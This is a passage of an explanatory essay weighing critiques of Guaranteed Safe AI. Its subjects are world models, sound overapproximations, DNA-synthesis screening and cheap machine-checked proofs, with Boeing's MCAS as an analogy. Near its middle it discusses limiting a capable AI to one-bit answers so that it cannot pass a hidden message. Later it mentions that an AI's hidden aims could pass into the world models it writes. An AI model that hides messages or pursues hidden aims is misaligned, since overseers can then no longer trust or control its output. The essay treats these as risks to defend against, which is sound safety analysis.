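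Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, largely accepts this. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, she writes that natural language is so open that formally specifying safety for chatbots "seems intractable". She recommends the approach for domains scientists already understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. This is a large concession, because chatbots are the AI product most people use, and most of the filters in the earlier cases protect chatbots. A secure power grid would still limit what an attacker could do with a chatbot's help.

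### Whether a model of the world can be good enough

Other critics object to the world model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, likes formal verification. But in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he says that the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Ammann also quotes Andrew Dickson, who points to the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers verified that its software had no internal bugs, but they had no proof about the landing itself, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the program. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

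Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model may correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees even if it can't predict the temperature itself. If a model allows for everything that could really happen, along with some things that couldn't, then whatever is safe in the model is safe in reality. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation. The FAA's new requirement for the 737 MAX works in much the same way. The precise assumption that pilots would react within three seconds was false, but Boeing could design an aircraft around the vaguer, true assumption that they may be slow.

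The argument about DNA shows why finding such an assumption matters. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesisers to run only when given a proof that the product is safe. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists don't even know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Ammann answers that nobody has to simulate a whole body. She suggests that to show a virus can't infect people, it is enough to check every protein it makes against every protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair would let the virus in.

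Her version is far more practical than simulating a patient for years, though she agrees it is beyond current capabilities. It would also produce false positives by blocking some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. The test covers only one route to harm. A sequence that codes for a toxin, or a virus that destroys crops, could pass because it doesn't infect people.

Some of the objections are to claims that not all proponents make. Hatfield-Dodds says that a modern model has far too many weights to verify, but Ammann agrees and does not propose to verify them. Dickson says the proponents promise failure rates of zero, but Martinez Suñe replies that the paper allows a specification to include a probability of harm. Dickson's criticism better fits Tegmark and Omohundro, who write about AI that provably cannot do what people forbid.

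In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls the programme "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. He also argues that monitoring a system after deployment would be pointless if its developers really had a guarantee. The drone example suggests that monitoring would still be useful. The drone's proof holds only while the brakes work as assumed, so it makes sense to check them in flight. His objection to the word "guaranteed" is stronger, because many people will take it to mean more than "safe if these assumptions hold".

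Another commenter asks how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, such as an equivalent of "pilots may be slow" for someone talking to a persuasive AI. The 737 MAX is of limited help here because Boeing could make the aircraft depend less on its pilots, while a chatbot acts only through its readers. A model that allows for every possible reader would block nearly every answer.

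Ammann's best reply for very capable systems is to limit how much they can communicate. If a task has exactly one correct answer, and the verifier requires a proof of that, the AI can only give the answer or decline. It can therefore pass on at most one bit of information, which leaves no room for a hidden message. This approach has limited use because few of the things people ask of AI have exactly one correct answer.

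### What cheap machine-written proofs change

For a long time the obvious objection to all this was the cost. People have proved the correctness of an entire small operating-system kernel, seL4, but Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort as gargantuan. They divide the production of proof-carrying code into four steps:

1. Discover the algorithm or knowledge the program needs.
2. Write the specification.
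3. Write code that should meet it.
4. Prove that the code does.

In 2023 they thought the last two steps were the really hard ones and expected AI to take them over. Ammann, writing within about a year of the 2024 paper, reported that AI's success rate on miniF2F, a standard set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in twelve months. That figure is now well out of date, since by 2026 AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs of new research results.

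People can use these proofs without trusting the AI that wrote them, because a separate checker can reject invalid ones. Dalrymple and colleagues note that humans can write such a checker in a few hundred lines of code.

This should make hand-written rules considerably more reliable. Proofs are now practical for payment limits, access checks and the interpreters that control AI agents, where until recently developers had to rely on testing. Ammann also argues that an AI that finds bugs is equally useful to attackers and defenders, while a proof that a whole class of bugs is absent helps only defenders. Proofs could therefore become more valuable as AI gets better at finding flaws.

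They help much less with the second step, which Tegmark and Omohundro want to leave to humans. A login system that provably admits nobody without valid credentials will still admit a thief with a stolen password. A system that admits nobody also meets that specification, so the engineer has to remember to require that it admit the right people. The checker won't catch a careless specification, because it only checks whether the proof is valid.

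AI can also help with specifications, for example by producing surprising cases that a draft allows so the engineer can check whether they were intended. That would probably catch many oversights. But Ammann doesn't want AI to write the world models by itself. Its mistakes, or any hidden aims, would pass into everything built on them, so someone has to read the models and decide whether they are true.

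If Boeing had had these tools when it designed MCAS, an AI could have proved that the software followed its written rules and searched for a way that one false sensor reading might lead to a crash. The search would probably have found one if it used a model in which pilots sometimes take ten seconds to respond. If the model had included Boeing's assumption of three seconds, the search might have found nothing, and Boeing could have shown the FAA a proof that relied on that assumption.
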